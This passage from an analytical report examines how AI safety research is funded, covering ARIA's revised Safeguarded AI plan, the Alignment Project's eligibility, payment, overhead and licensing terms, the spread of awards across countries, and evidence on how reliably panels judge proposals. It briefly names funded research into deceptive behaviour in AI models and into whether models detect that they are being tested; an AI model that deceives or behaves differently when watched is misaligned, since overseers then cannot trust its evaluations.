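Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, divides the work on tools into four parts. One group develops mathematical languages for models and specifications. Another builds software to store and check proofs, and a third designs ways for people to write and inspect specifications. The last group studies who should decide which risks are acceptable. These parts depend on one another far more than the Alignment Project's do. Proof-checking software is little use without a language for stating the proofs, and a perfect proof that a system meets the wrong specification could be dangerous.

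Such a plan is fragile because its parts depend on one another. If a plan needs all four of its parts to succeed, and each independently has a 70% chance, the plan has only a 24% chance of succeeding. ARIA can reduce the risk by funding several teams to work on the same part or by making parts useful on their own, but either change makes its approach more like an ordinary open call.

ARIA eventually dropped Technical Area 2, the part of its programme on the machine learning itself. It had first paid a handful of teams to develop proposals. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) then offered a single £18 million grant for the whole area, to be awarded on the plan for governing the new organisation as well as the research plan. For the first phase, ARIA's *Call for proposals* (2025) allowed ARIA to share one team's general ideas about governance with rival teams, and asked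 applicants to explain any concerns about this.

ARIA cancelled the competition for the £18 million shortly before applications were due on 1 October 2025. David Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations over the previous year, and many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon without it. He had come to think it more likely than not that he would reject every team. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

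ARIA moved the £18 million to the work on tools. Nora Ammann, who has since become the programme's director, says it also changed its plans because early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The name Technical Area 2 now refers to applications of the tools. In May 2026 Ammann reported that the tooling work was fully funded and that some money remained for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

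ARIA's forecast of AI progress proved wrong before its mathematics could be tested. A plan from early 2024 lasted less than two years in its original form, which is a serious warning to anyone designing a long programme in this field. But central direction helped ARIA limit the damage, because someone was responsible for asking whether the £18 million still made sense and could act on the answer before ARIA spent the money. In a call with 60 separate grants, progress elsewhere could make several projects pointless, and nobody would have the same reason to check. Much of the burden of ARIA's change of plan fell on the teams that had prepared bids for the cancelled competition.

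### Shared lists and looser ones

Schmidt Sciences gave applicants looser direction in 2026. Its *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) compares the development of frontier AI to alchemy and offers questions to guide applicants. Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP* (2026) lists the three aims behind those questions: to characterise and forecast misalignment, to develop measurements and interventions that generalise, and to oversee superhuman systems and deal with risks from multiple agents. A proposal doesn't have to match any question exactly if it clearly advances the scientific objective of its section. A researcher can therefore pursue the funder's aim by a different method, which is harder under Open Philanthropy's more detailed criteria.

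A funder can also run broad and narrow calls at the same time. In the same season, Schmidt Sciences opened a pilot programme for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. The Frontier Model Forum reported that the AI Safety Fund issued separate requests on topics including biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. The Challenge Fund set four problems in AI security but accepted proposals on others. Thinking Machines Lab described its list as "non-exhaustive on purpose".

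Each of these lists belongs to a single funder or programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is an attempt at a list that many countries could share. More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including government representatives and researchers from universities and AI developers, contributed to it around a conference in April 2025. The organisers revised the text over several rounds of comments to bring out points of broad agreement. Contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include staff of the Shanghai AI Lab, India's Ministry of Electronics and IT, the EU AI Office and the British, Korean and Japanese AI institutes.

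A shared list of priorities could help funders see which topics they all consider important, even if their governments would never agree to a joint fund. But the list has no grant budget, so its influence depends on whether funders use it. It also has to satisfy more than 100 people, so funders are unlikely to learn from it what to leave out, which is what those with limited money most need to know.

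The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* drew on earlier lists by AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others. The UK AI Security Institute referred its applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory. Anthropic's alignment researchers have also published a list, which Anthropic calls a "tasting menu", with no offer of support. A topic could appear on all of these lists because several groups separately judged it important, or because they read one another's work.

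### Concentrate or spread?

Supporters of directed calls can argue that scattered projects rarely add up to a solution, and that a funder who has studied the field should use what it has learned. Supporters of broad calls can reply that the field is too young for anyone to have learned enough. Which side is right depends partly on how confident the funder can be in its own judgment.

Suppose a problem has five possible approaches, exactly one of which can work, and a funder can pay for ten projects. Each project on the right approach has an independent 20% chance of solving the problem, and projects on the other approaches have no chance. If *n* projects take the right approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The table shows the funder's overall chance of success, depending on how likely its favourite approach is to be the right one.

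| How the funder spreads ten projects | Favourite has a 20% chance of being right | Favourite has a 50% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| All ten on the favourite | 18% | 45% |
| Two on each approach | 36% | 36% |
| Six on the favourite, one on each of the others | 31% | 47% |

Giving every project to the favourite approach beats an even spread only if the favourite has more than about a 40% chance of being right. If the chance is 50%, a compromise does slightly better than either extreme. Taking four projects from the favourite lowers the overall chance of success by about 8 percentage points, and giving one to each of the four neglected approaches raises it by 10. Open Philanthropy's stars and daggers resemble this compromise, although its high bar for the areas with daggers may in practice mean that it funds no projects there.

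The numbers are invented, and changing the assumptions can reverse the result. If an approach needs at least five projects with shared tools before any of them can succeed, the even spread achieves nothing. ARIA's plan depends on an assumption like this. The calculation also assumes that projects are equally good in every area, which makes the even spread look better than it is if evaluators choose better in fields they know.

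For alignment, low confidence seems right at present. Open Philanthropy's doubts about existing techniques support this, as does OpenAI's argument for funding work that would still be useful if the leading methods failed to keep up with more capable systems. OpenAI made that argument when it joined the Alignment Project, as Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported. Both organizations had reasons to express doubts in public, but OpenAI gains little by casting doubt on the leading methods, since its own are among them.

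Some theoretical areas are also very small. The 2025 edition of the Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, lists six papers under the learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. It lists ten under natural abstractions, a theory of how minds and machines form concepts. A single grant could noticeably increase the work done in areas this small but would make little difference to a popular one. The counts do not show whether researchers have overlooked these areas or tried them and lost interest, and a funder that looks for neglected topics will find both kinds.

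The Alignment Project clearly reached people outside mainstream machine learning, but its awards provide little evidence so far on whether the call's long list of disciplines attracted them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says the 60 winners span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, though its announcement does not give the number in each. The winners at Stanford include specialists in statistics and operations research, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. To find out whether the list made a difference, AISI would need to publish applications and awards by area and ask applicants whether they had planned to work on alignment anyway.

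The best design for one call depends on what other funders support, because the spread of research across all funders is what matters for the field. Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder in the area in 2025, according to Transformer, so its evaluators' biases had unusually large effects. A second funder with the same preferences would have added less than one with different preferences. AISI's choice of topics that it thought others underrated was therefore sensible, even if some of those topics produce no useful results.

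Funders can also correct a poor list if they run another round. Open Philanthropy expected its priorities to change, and the UK AI Security Institute planned to describe its thinner areas in more detail in later versions of its agenda. But if the Alignment Project has no second round, the uneven 2025 list will be its only one.

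## Who may apply from which country, and on what terms

Besides a suitable topic, a researcher needs an employer or host that the funder can pay. The Alignment Project was open to universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams worldwide, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) placed no restriction on applicants' nationality. Even so, some applicants could meet the project's other conditions much more easily than others.

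### From eligibility to contract

The UK AI Security Institute first needs to know what kind of organisation employs the applicant. Its guidance defines an academic institution as one that can receive money from its own country's research funding agency. A university in the United States, for example, qualifies if it is eligible for grants from the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health. A non-profit must be registered as one where it is based.

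The lecturer's university therefore qualifies if Kenya's research funding agency can fund it. Under this rule, AISI does not have to judge foreign universities itself, but it relies on other countries' decisions about which institutions are eligible for funding. A good research group could fail the test because its national agency supports only a short list of institutions, although it might still qualify as part of a non-profit.

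The lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole period of the grant. The lecturer has one, but her student can join only as a collaborator unless the university employs him. Many universities in Germany and Scandinavia employ their doctoral students, so a student with the same idea might qualify there but not in Nairobi. The UK AI Security Institute said it would ask a shortlisted team with an ineligible leader to name an employed member instead of rejecting the team. If the lecturer moves to another university during the project, the grant agreement ends because it is with her original employer.

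AISI then carries out due diligence on the university by verifying its registration, assessing its finances and checking for risks of fraud and money laundering. An application that fails these checks does not proceed. The colleague at the second university doesn't need to belong to the host, but the funder will pay only the host, which passes on his share and bears the risk if he does not deliver.

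If the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds AISI, pays for the project, the university has to sign DSIT's standard agreement. English law governs the agreement, and AISI told applicants that the terms were not negotiable. The university must keep its records for seven years and provide an independent auditor's assurance each year that it spent the grant on the project. It must also try to ensure that no money reaches people or groups associated with terrorism, including those on British, EU, United Nations and World Bank lists.

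### Sterling and payment in arrears

The lecturer will pay salaries in Kenyan shillings but must budget in pounds. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, tells applicants abroad to convert at the Bank of England's exchange rate on the day they apply, or at a commercial rate if the Bank does not publish one.

This fixes the size of the grant in pounds but not what it will buy. Suppose £1 is worth 150 units of the local currency when the project starts and 135 units six months later. A payment of £20,000 then covers 2.7 million units of salaries instead of 3 million, leaving the team 10% short. The team cannot budget for this because the cost guidance excludes contingency costs. If the local currency fell instead, the team would have money left over.

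By default, DSIT pays in sterling into a UK bank account. It may pay in a foreign currency where that is more efficient, but the recipient must then manage the exchange-rate risk and pay the bank charges. If large gains or losses build up, DSIT and the recipient decide together how to handle them.

Payment in arrears is probably a bigger obstacle. The university must pay for the work before DSIT pays the claim. The university submits each month's claim by the tenth working day of the following month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim.

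If the project costs £20,000 a month, the university pays that amount in January and submits its claim in mid-February. Even if DSIT approves the claim the same day, the money may not arrive until mid-March. By then the university has also paid for February and half of March, so it has spent about £50,000 of its own money on a £240,000 project. The agreement sets no deadline for approval, and a delay would increase that sum.

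The university also takes a risk when it hires people, because either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice and DSIT will not pay the costs of dismissing staff. If DSIT thinks progress is unsatisfactory, it can stop paying and ask for some or all of the grant back, although it must normally give the university a chance to put things right.

These terms protect taxpayers, since a funder that has not yet paid does not have to recover money from a university abroad. OpenAI accepted more risk in its call. It aimed to transfer the money within a month of preliminary approval and planned annual payments for some longer grants. It asked grantees for a brief email every quarter and was willing to negotiate the contract, especially with universities. OpenAI was spending its own money, so it did not have to account to a parliament for grants that went wrong.

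### Who pays for the building

A university also pays for offices, electricity, accountants and computer networks that many projects share. Funders call these expenses overheads, or indirect costs, and differ widely in how much of them they will cover.

The Alignment Project let applicants claim no overheads, claim overheads of 20% of their labour costs without further paperwork, or calculate a figure for AISI to review. OpenAI capped overheads for universities at 10% of direct costs, meaning the costs of the project itself. Schmidt Sciences allows overheads of 10% of the project's cost.

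Suppose a project has direct costs of £200,000, including £150,000 for salaries, and the university calculates its overheads at £60,000.

| Rule | Overheads the funder pays | Shortfall for the university |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 20% of labour costs | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Alignment Project, calculated figure accepted in full | £60,000 | None |
| OpenAI, 10% of direct costs | £20,000 | £40,000 |
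| Schmidt Sciences, 10% of the whole project | About £22,200 | About £37,800 |

The Schmidt Sciences figure is slightly higher than OpenAI's because it is based on the assumption that the 10% applies to the total including overheads (£22,200 is a tenth of £222,200). If the 10% applies only to direct costs, the two rules give the same result.

The Alignment Project's 20% option pays less to projects that need a lot of computing. If salaries made up only £50,000 of the same £200,000, it would pay £10,000, half of what OpenAI would allow. The two rules pay the same when salaries are half of direct costs.

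Funders have a reasonable argument for a low cap on overheads. With £2.6 million, a funder could support ten of these projects at full overheads or eleven under OpenAI's rule. The university also has to heat its buildings whether or not it gets the grant, so one more project probably adds less than £60,000 to its bills.

A university that takes on many such projects still faces a shortfall. A rich university can cover it from its endowment or from general government funding, and may think the prestige worth the money, while a poorer one may have to turn down the grant. The Alignment Project lets a university avoid the shortfall by calculating its true costs, but AISI warned that it would process applications much faster if they used the 20% option. The calculation also takes time and good accounts, which small institutions are less likely to have.

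### Companies and subsidies

The Alignment Project has an extra rule for enterprises (organisations that sell goods or services), because British law limits the subsidies public bodies can give them. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that an enterprise might be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in grants classed as minimal financial assistance over the previous three fiscal years. A university that does basic research does not normally count as an enterprise, but a research body that sells AI models might.

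The limit counts grants under a UK law, so a London start-up that has already won several government grants could reach it, but a start-up in Nairobi that has never received British public money is unlikely to. A company that reaches the limit can still seek private investment through the project if it is willing to give up equity.

Universities and non-profits must also meet DSIT's grant condition that the funded work is not commercial and does not subsidise any other business of the recipient. A non-profit that studies how to test AI systems and also sells tests to companies would therefore have to keep the two activities separate.

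### Who can use and publish the results

Grantees own what they create under the DSIT agreement, but they must give DSIT a free, permanent and worldwide licence to use it to support other projects. DSIT can reproduce, publish and sell the material, and can pass these rights on to others. A mathematician who plans to put her proofs online anyway gives up little, but a start-up has much more to lose, since DSIT could let a competitor use its code.

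The agreement also defines the licensed material more broadly than it needs to, as everything the recipient produces during the funding period, without expressly limiting it to the funded project. DSIT presumably does not want a licence to a whole university's output for a year, but a university lawyer would want to correct the definition, and the terms are not negotiable.

AISI left restrictions on publication to be settled case by case, but the standard agreement for projects funded by DSIT has no clause requiring DSIT to approve papers, and it allows grantees to spend the grant on publishing results. Grantees may also give the government independent, evidence-based advice, but they may not spend the grant on lobbying.

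However, the agreement lets DSIT stop paying if any employee of the recipient brings the department "into disrepute". A researcher who found serious faults in AISI's own methods might worry about that clause, even if DSIT never intended to use it against honest criticism. OpenAI simply expected all its grantees to make their results public.

### Small institutions and independent researchers

Payment in arrears is the term most likely to exclude a small organisation with a good proposal. A large university could easily wait for £50,000, but a non-profit with £30,000 in the bank could not pay its staff until the money arrived. Exchange rates, audits and unpaid overheads make the problem worse for small institutions abroad.

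In exceptional cases, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) would consider making one advance payment. If the non-profit received £40,000 before it started, it would have to find only about £10,000 from its own reserves. But AISI decides case by case and published no standard amount, so applicants could not count on an advance when planning their budgets. The project also covers all eligible costs, so poorer institutions do not have to look for a second funder.

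The rule on employment contracts is the first obstacle for independent researchers. AISI told applicants in one reply that it would usually pair such researchers with a host organisation to receive and manage the grant, and in another that it would decide case by case. It did not say whether the host would have to employ the researcher. Founding a non-profit instead is expensive, because applicants cannot charge the set-up costs to the grant.

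The call was also only partly open to beginners. The UK AI Security Institute invited applications from people "just beginning to explore" its research areas, but it later advised career changers that approval was less likely without evidence that they had successfully delivered work in the field. The cost guidance excludes training. A software engineer who wants to leave industry may have no research record to point to, whereas an economics professor who is new to alignment has a long one.

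### Calls limited to one country

A funder can avoid many of these difficulties by supporting only institutions in its own country. It then deals with one currency and one legal system, and probably already knows most of the universities. NSF normally gives its grants to US organisations, as it did in its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, so a Kenyan university could not have competed for that money on equal terms.

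The Alignment Project combines the two approaches. The leaders of its four projects with Canadian funding competed internationally but are paid from within Canada.

DSIT, by contrast, sends British public money abroad. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, announced that DSIT would fund three of its principal investigators for two years. The grant pays for five researchers to work full time on whether AI models can detect that someone is testing them.

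The UK can use the results of the research it funds wherever the researchers live, provided they publish them or DSIT exercises its licence. But when British taxpayers pay for jobs in Germany, the UK loses the local benefit of training people and building up a research group. How much that matters depends on whether the British government mainly wants safer AI systems or a stronger British research sector.

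### Applications from 42 countries, awards in eight

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The 60 awards went to projects from eight countries, the trade publication Government Technology reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

AISI's announcement does not give the number of awards by country, but three of the eight countries can be identified from individual projects. The United States has at least two awards, one for the economics project at Yale and MIT and one for a Stanford project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli on making the results of AI training more predictable. Canada has at least five, counting the four projects with Canadian funding and LawZero in Montreal. Germany has at least one, the project in Tübingen. These are only eight of the 60 awards, so they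 are weak evidence of each country's share.

The drop from 42 countries to eight may not be strong evidence that the judges favoured a few places. About 7.5% of applications succeeded, so a country that sent only one would usually win nothing even if the judges treated every country alike. The expected number of winning countries therefore depends heavily on how many applications each country sent. The table assumes that every application had the same independent 7.5% chance of success.

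| Where 800 applications came from | Countries expected to win at least one award |
|---|---|
| About 19 from each of the 42 countries | 32 |
| 600 from five countries, the rest spread evenly | 18 |
| 763 from five countries, one from each of the others | 8 |

Equal chances could therefore have produced eight winning countries only if applications were extremely concentrated. If the other 37 countries sent 200 applications between them, as in the middle row, eight would be surprisingly few, and applications from some countries would almost certainly have had a lower chance of success than those from others.

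This difference could have several causes. Countries with many alignment researchers probably sent more and stronger proposals, because their applicants had experienced colleagues to consult. AISI also judged whether each team had the expertise and track record to carry out its project, which would favour established research centres even if newer groups had equally good ideas. The published totals don't show how much of the difference is due to the quality of the ideas and how much to the advantages of where applicants worked.

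Money reserved for Canada explains at most some of the Canadian awards. Canada would probably be among the eight winning countries without it, since LawZero is not one of the four projects that the Canadian programme funded. The reserved money could still have increased Canada's share.

The effect of the eligibility rules is harder to judge. AISI has not published how many applications failed its checks, or where those applications came from. Some researchers may also have decided not to apply after reading the terms on payment and employment, and the figure of 800 would not include them.

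AISI could narrow the explanations by publishing the number of applications, failed checks, shortlisted proposals and awards for each country. If teams in one country sent 40 applications and none reached the shortlist of 101, the payment terms could not be the main reason that none won an award, because those teams had been willing to apply. If several reached the shortlist and then withdrew over the contract, the terms would be the likely reason.

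## How proposals are judged

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications for the Alignment Project, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. At least 700 applications therefore failed based on a short form, and only 41 failed at the full-proposal stage.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Each applicant to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first submitted an expression of interest (EOI). It allowed 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for the deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget, which could be a rough estimate. Applicants also listed their five most relevant pieces of earlier work. AISI told them that asking for more money would not hurt their chances if they justified it.

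After an eligibility check, the Research Sponsors read the EOIs and judged them on five criteria.

| Criterion | What the applicant had to show |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the project's aims, preferably in a listed research area |
| Feasibility | Clear goals and methods, and a realistic plan for the time, money and risks |
| Innovation | A new approach that goes beyond small improvements to existing work |
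| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a way for them to reach the people who could use them |
| Capacity | A team with the expertise and track record to do the work, and a reasonable budget |

An application had to pass all five criteria. If a proposal has an independent 80% chance of passing each one, it has only about a one-in-three chance of passing them all. A brilliant idea could not make up for a thin track record, as it could if the reviewers averaged the scores. Mathematicians may have had particular trouble with actionability, since decades can pass before a theorem is used. But the UK AI Security Institute told applicants that it would evaluate EOIs "holistically", so it is unclear how strictly the Sponsors applied the rule.

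Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to turn the EOI into a full proposal with a project plan and a detailed budget. Their Sponsor advised them on scope, methods, risks and costs, and checked the proposal before they submitted it. A panel that excluded the Sponsors reviewed the full proposals and made recommendations, and a selection board made the final decisions. Individual funders could also score proposals by their own criteria.

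| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Applications open | 30 July 2025 |
| EOIs due | 10 September 2025 |
| First-stage results | 17 September 2025 (planned) |
| Full proposals due | 15 October 2025 (planned) |
| Funding decisions | 5–19 November 2025 (planned) |
| Public announcement | 20 February 2026 |

The UK government announced the awards on the last day of the AI Impact Summit in India, three months after the latest planned date for decisions. This doesn't show that the judging ran late, because governments often save good news for summits and the winners may have heard much earlier.

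The UK AI Security Institute reports "800+" applications for the round, so at most 12.6% of applications reached the shortlist and at most 7.5% won a grant. Of the shortlisted applications, 59% won a grant.

The 59% success rate among shortlisted proposals is probably due in large part to funding added after launch. If £27 million pays for 60 projects, the £15 million available at launch would have paid for about 33 of the same average size, or a third of the shortlist. The overall success rate would then have been about 4%, with the same proposals and judges.

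Applicants rejected at the first stage received no individual feedback. AISI invited them to revise their proposals for a later round, but it has not opened one. Hundreds of researchers therefore don't know whether they were rejected because of their idea, their team or the way they explained the idea.

### What a week of reading allows

The EOIs could contain up to 960,000 words in total, and AISI planned to give applicants their results five working days after the deadline. At 20 minutes per form, reading every form once would take about 267 hours, or a full week for seven people. Reading every form twice would take 13 or 14 people a week. An institute with more than 100 technical staff could manage that, particularly if it started on early applications before the deadline, but reviewers would have had little time to discuss disagreements.

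Other calls allowed more time for review. The UK AI Security Institute (2025) gave itself two to four weeks for the first stage of its Challenge Fund, but may have taken longer, since it set the date before it knew how many people would apply. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute took about three weeks to review some 300 applications.

In twenty minutes, a reviewer can reject a proposal that has nothing to do with alignment or that asks for £900,000 without explaining why, but is much less likely to notice that a researcher has put a new label on old work. After following the 2015 grants for a year and a half, Open Philanthropy became more worried about projects that nominally addressed AI safety but continued what the researchers would have done anyway. This risk is especially high in a call aimed at economists and mathematicians. If an economist replaces "worker" with "AI agent" in a familiar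 model, a reviewer needs to know both fields to tell whether the proposal makes the connection AISI was looking for or only changes the vocabulary.

Suppose 120 of the 800 EOIs are excellent, and a reader recognises an excellent one 70% of the time and wrongly passes 2.5% of the others. The shortlist then has 101 EOIs, 84 excellent and 17 not. Even a very good later panel cannot select the other 36 excellent EOIs, because it never sees them.

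A second, independent reader would help if AISI invited everyone whom at least one reader liked. The shortlist would then include about 109 of the 120 excellent proposals, but it would grow by 42 applicants, to about 143. Those 42 would each have to write a full proposal, and most of them might get nothing for it. The error rates behind these figures are invented, and AISI could estimate the real ones only by having different people read some of the same EOIs separately.

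### Coaching before the final decision

The four weeks with a Research Sponsor are the most unusual part of the process, and they are easiest to justify for newcomers. A game theorist may have a good theorem and not know that one of its assumptions fails for every AI system in use, which a Sponsor can point out in an hour. Without that help, a panel would partly reward applicants for already knowing how to write for alignment funders. Advice that improves the research plan also improves the research, because the team will follow that plan.

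But a Sponsor has opinions about alignment too, and an applicant seeking up to £1 million would find them hard to ignore. A proposal to show that debate between AI systems cannot work as a safety method could gradually become a proposal to improve it. Nobody has reported such a case, and the Sponsor might even be right to suggest the change. If it happened often, though, the call would fund fewer of the dissenting proposals it was set up to attract.

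Sponsors do not sit on the final panel, but this safeguard covers only the last stage, where at most 41 proposals failed. The Sponsors had already judged the expressions of interest, so an idea they disliked never reached the independent panel. They had also helped shape the proposals that the panel read.

Coaching can make the panel's task harder by narrowing the gap between proposals. For example, two proposals might deserve 5 and 8 out of 10 before coaching but appear to deserve 8 and 9 afterwards. If panel members' scores can easily be off by a point, they will now choose the weaker proposal fairly often. This is a serious problem only if the Sponsor improved the writing without improving the plan. Applicants may also have received unequal help, because AISI let each Sponsor and applicant decide how often to meet.

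AISI could test whether expressions of interest (EOIs) or full proposals better predict how projects turn out, since it holds both for every funded project. It could ask experts who took no part in the round to score the EOIs and full proposals separately, with applicants' names removed, and later compare both sets of scores with the projects' results.

### Staff decisions and outside reviewers

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call relied on conversations instead of a panel. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and staff asked the promising ones for their research plans, timeline and budget. For a small grant, these details and a short video call would usually be enough. For larger grants, staff would discuss their biggest doubts with the applicant. They aimed to decide within about two months of the application.

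A conversation with an applicant can settle in minutes a question that a panel reading only the proposal would have to guess at, but the result depends heavily on who is asking. Because Open Philanthropy evaluated applications as they arrived, its staff had to compare each one with a general standard instead of with the other applications. A funder with a fixed budget that did this might fund a good proposal in February and then lack the money for an excellent one in April. Open Philanthropy had less reason to worry because it could spend well above the planned $40 million.

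OpenAI put more weight on speed. Its call closed on 18 February 2024, according to Northwestern University's *OpenAI*, a notice to the university's researchers, and OpenAI had promised replies within four weeks of that date. It told applicants that "Concrete, clear, and concise wins the day" and asked them to keep the main application short, with the option of attaching longer material. A quick answer helps a doctoral student choosing between a grant and a job offer. But rewarding concise writing may favour fluent English speakers over others with equally good ideas, which would work against the call's aim of attracting new people from anywhere.

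The Future of Life Institute's first call looked much more like an ordinary science competition. According to the institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), applicants had to submit a summary of 300 to 500 words, and those invited back could then submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists ranked them. The process ran from 22 January to 1 July, according to the institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015).

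The 2015 call also rated proposals differently from AISI, by their expected benefit per dollar. Reviewers could support a long shot if success would be important enough. For example, a project with a 5% chance of producing something worth 100 units has an expected value of 5, while one at the same cost with a 50% chance of producing something worth 5 units has an expected value of 2.5, so the long shot would rate higher. If every proposal had to pass a feasibility test, the long shot might never reach the panel. The 2015 rule seems better in principle for a field in which nobody knows what will work, although reviewers must estimate small probabilities and have no good way to do so.

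GiveWell, then the parent organisation of Open Philanthropy, described practical faults in the process soon afterwards. The call had advertised project grants of about $100,000 to $500,000, but finalists heard that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. They now had to write a long proposal for a small sum, and several told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. Those researchers stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out, and GiveWell suspected that the amount of work required for a small grant was one reason. It thought this might also help explain why the winners included rather little work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems.

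GiveWell also published a long list of personal ties to applicants. One applicant was a friend of several staff and a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. Five had links to an Oxford research institute where a GiveWell staff member had worked. In a small field, the people who understand a proposal best often know its author, so a funder that excluded all of them might have no competent reviewers left. Outside reviewers only partly solve this problem, because they come from the same field.

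Four rounds have published figures for both applications and awards.

| Round | Applications | Invited to second stage | Awards | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About 300 | About 75 | 37 | About 12% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2018 | 181 | No figure | 10 | 5.5% |
| AI Safety Fund, latest grants | Over 100 | No figure | 11 | At most 11% |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Over 800 | 101 | 60 | At most 7.5% |

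The figure of 75 comes from Tegmark (2015), *AI grant results*, which says reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants. About half of those invited won. The count of ten awards in 2018 comes from Conn (2018), *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*.

A low success rate can result from demanding judges, but also from a small budget, good publicity or an easy application form. The 2015 applicants asked for about $100 million and received about $7 million. The 2018 applicants asked for $47 million and received $2 million, so funding would have been harder to win in the second round even if the judges had applied the same standard.

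### Would another panel have chosen the same projects?

Medical research has much better data on how proposals are judged than alignment research does. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018) had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The reviewers followed the agency's usual procedure, writing critiques and giving scores. On average, two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications. An application's score seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on its content.

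A good reply is that NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with one another. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) examined real scores from NIH and another American review body for proposals of every quality. Agreement between reviewers was above 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Among only the best proposals, estimates of agreement often fell to zero. Reviewers can apparently separate good proposals from bad ones even when they can't reliably rank the good ones.

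The two papers suggest that AISI's first stage deserves more trust than its second. The 800 EOIs probably ranged from excellent to hopeless, and reviewers should have agreed on many of them, although they had much less to read than an NIH reviewer does. The 101 full proposals had already been through one round of selection and a month of coaching. Pier and colleagues found no agreement among reviewers in a similar situation.

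In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) measured how much chance affects the results of a whole funding round. They used panel members' scores for 2,705 proposals to Australia's main medical research funder. For each proposal, they drew a new set of scores at random from those its panel had given, allowing repeats, to simulate a slightly different panel. They then ranked all the proposals again to see which would have won, and repeated the process many times.

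About 9% of proposals won funding in every run, 61% never did, and the other 29% did in only some runs. Of the proposals that had received funding in reality, 59% would have missed out in some runs. The true role of chance may be larger, because panel members had discussed the proposals before scoring them, which probably brought their views closer together.

Defenders of peer review can point to the same numbers, since 70% of the proposals had the same result every time. They also have evidence from Li and Agha's *Big names or big ideas* (2015), which examined more than 130,000 funded NIH grants. After adjusting for applicants' earlier records, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, so reviewers' scores have some predictive value. Citations are a doubtful guide in alignment, though, because a result could matter a great deal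 to a few developers and attract little academic attention.

The field has one small piece of evidence of its own, from the 2015 round. When Open Philanthropy was considering whether to add money to that round, its adviser Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the review panel. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) records that he argued for 11 proposals at the first stage and that 10 of them advanced. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that those 10 would have been rejected without him.

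Four of the ten won grants. The panel rejected another four, and the records do not show whether the last two were still competing. The success rate for the ten was 40% if those two are counted and 50% if they are not, close to the rate for all the finalists. Proposals that the first readers would probably have rejected thus did about as well as the ones those readers liked. This is consistent with the first stage rejecting a fair number of good proposals, though ten is a very small sample and Amodei could have argued for them again in the final meetings.

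The funding cutoff also moved in that round. About eight of the 37 winning projects had been below it until Open Philanthropy contributed money. After reading their first-year reports, Open Philanthropy thought six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

AISI could run a cleaner version of this test in any future round. It could pick ten rejected EOIs at random from those that met the basic conditions, give them Sponsors, and send the full proposals to the panel without identifying them. This would add only ten full proposals to the round. If the screening works, almost none of the ten should win. If four or five win, AISI is losing many good proposals in each call.

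### The hours behind each award

Applying takes time that researchers could have spent on research. The funders have not measured how much, so any total depends on assumptions. If an EOI takes 10 hours and a full proposal another 60, the 800 EOIs took 8,000 hours and the 101 full proposals took 6,060. The total is 14,060 hours, or about 234 for each of the 60 awards. If all 800 applicants had written both documents, they would have spent 56,000 hours, or about 933 per award.

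| Assumption | Total hours | Hours per award |
|---|---|---|
| EOI 10 hours, full proposal 60, shortlist only | 14,060 | 234 |
| EOI 1 hour, full proposal 60, shortlist only | 6,860 | 114 |
| EOI 10 hours, full proposal 270, shortlist only | 35,270 | 588 |
| EOI 10 hours, full proposal 60, all 800 applicants | 56,000 | 933 |

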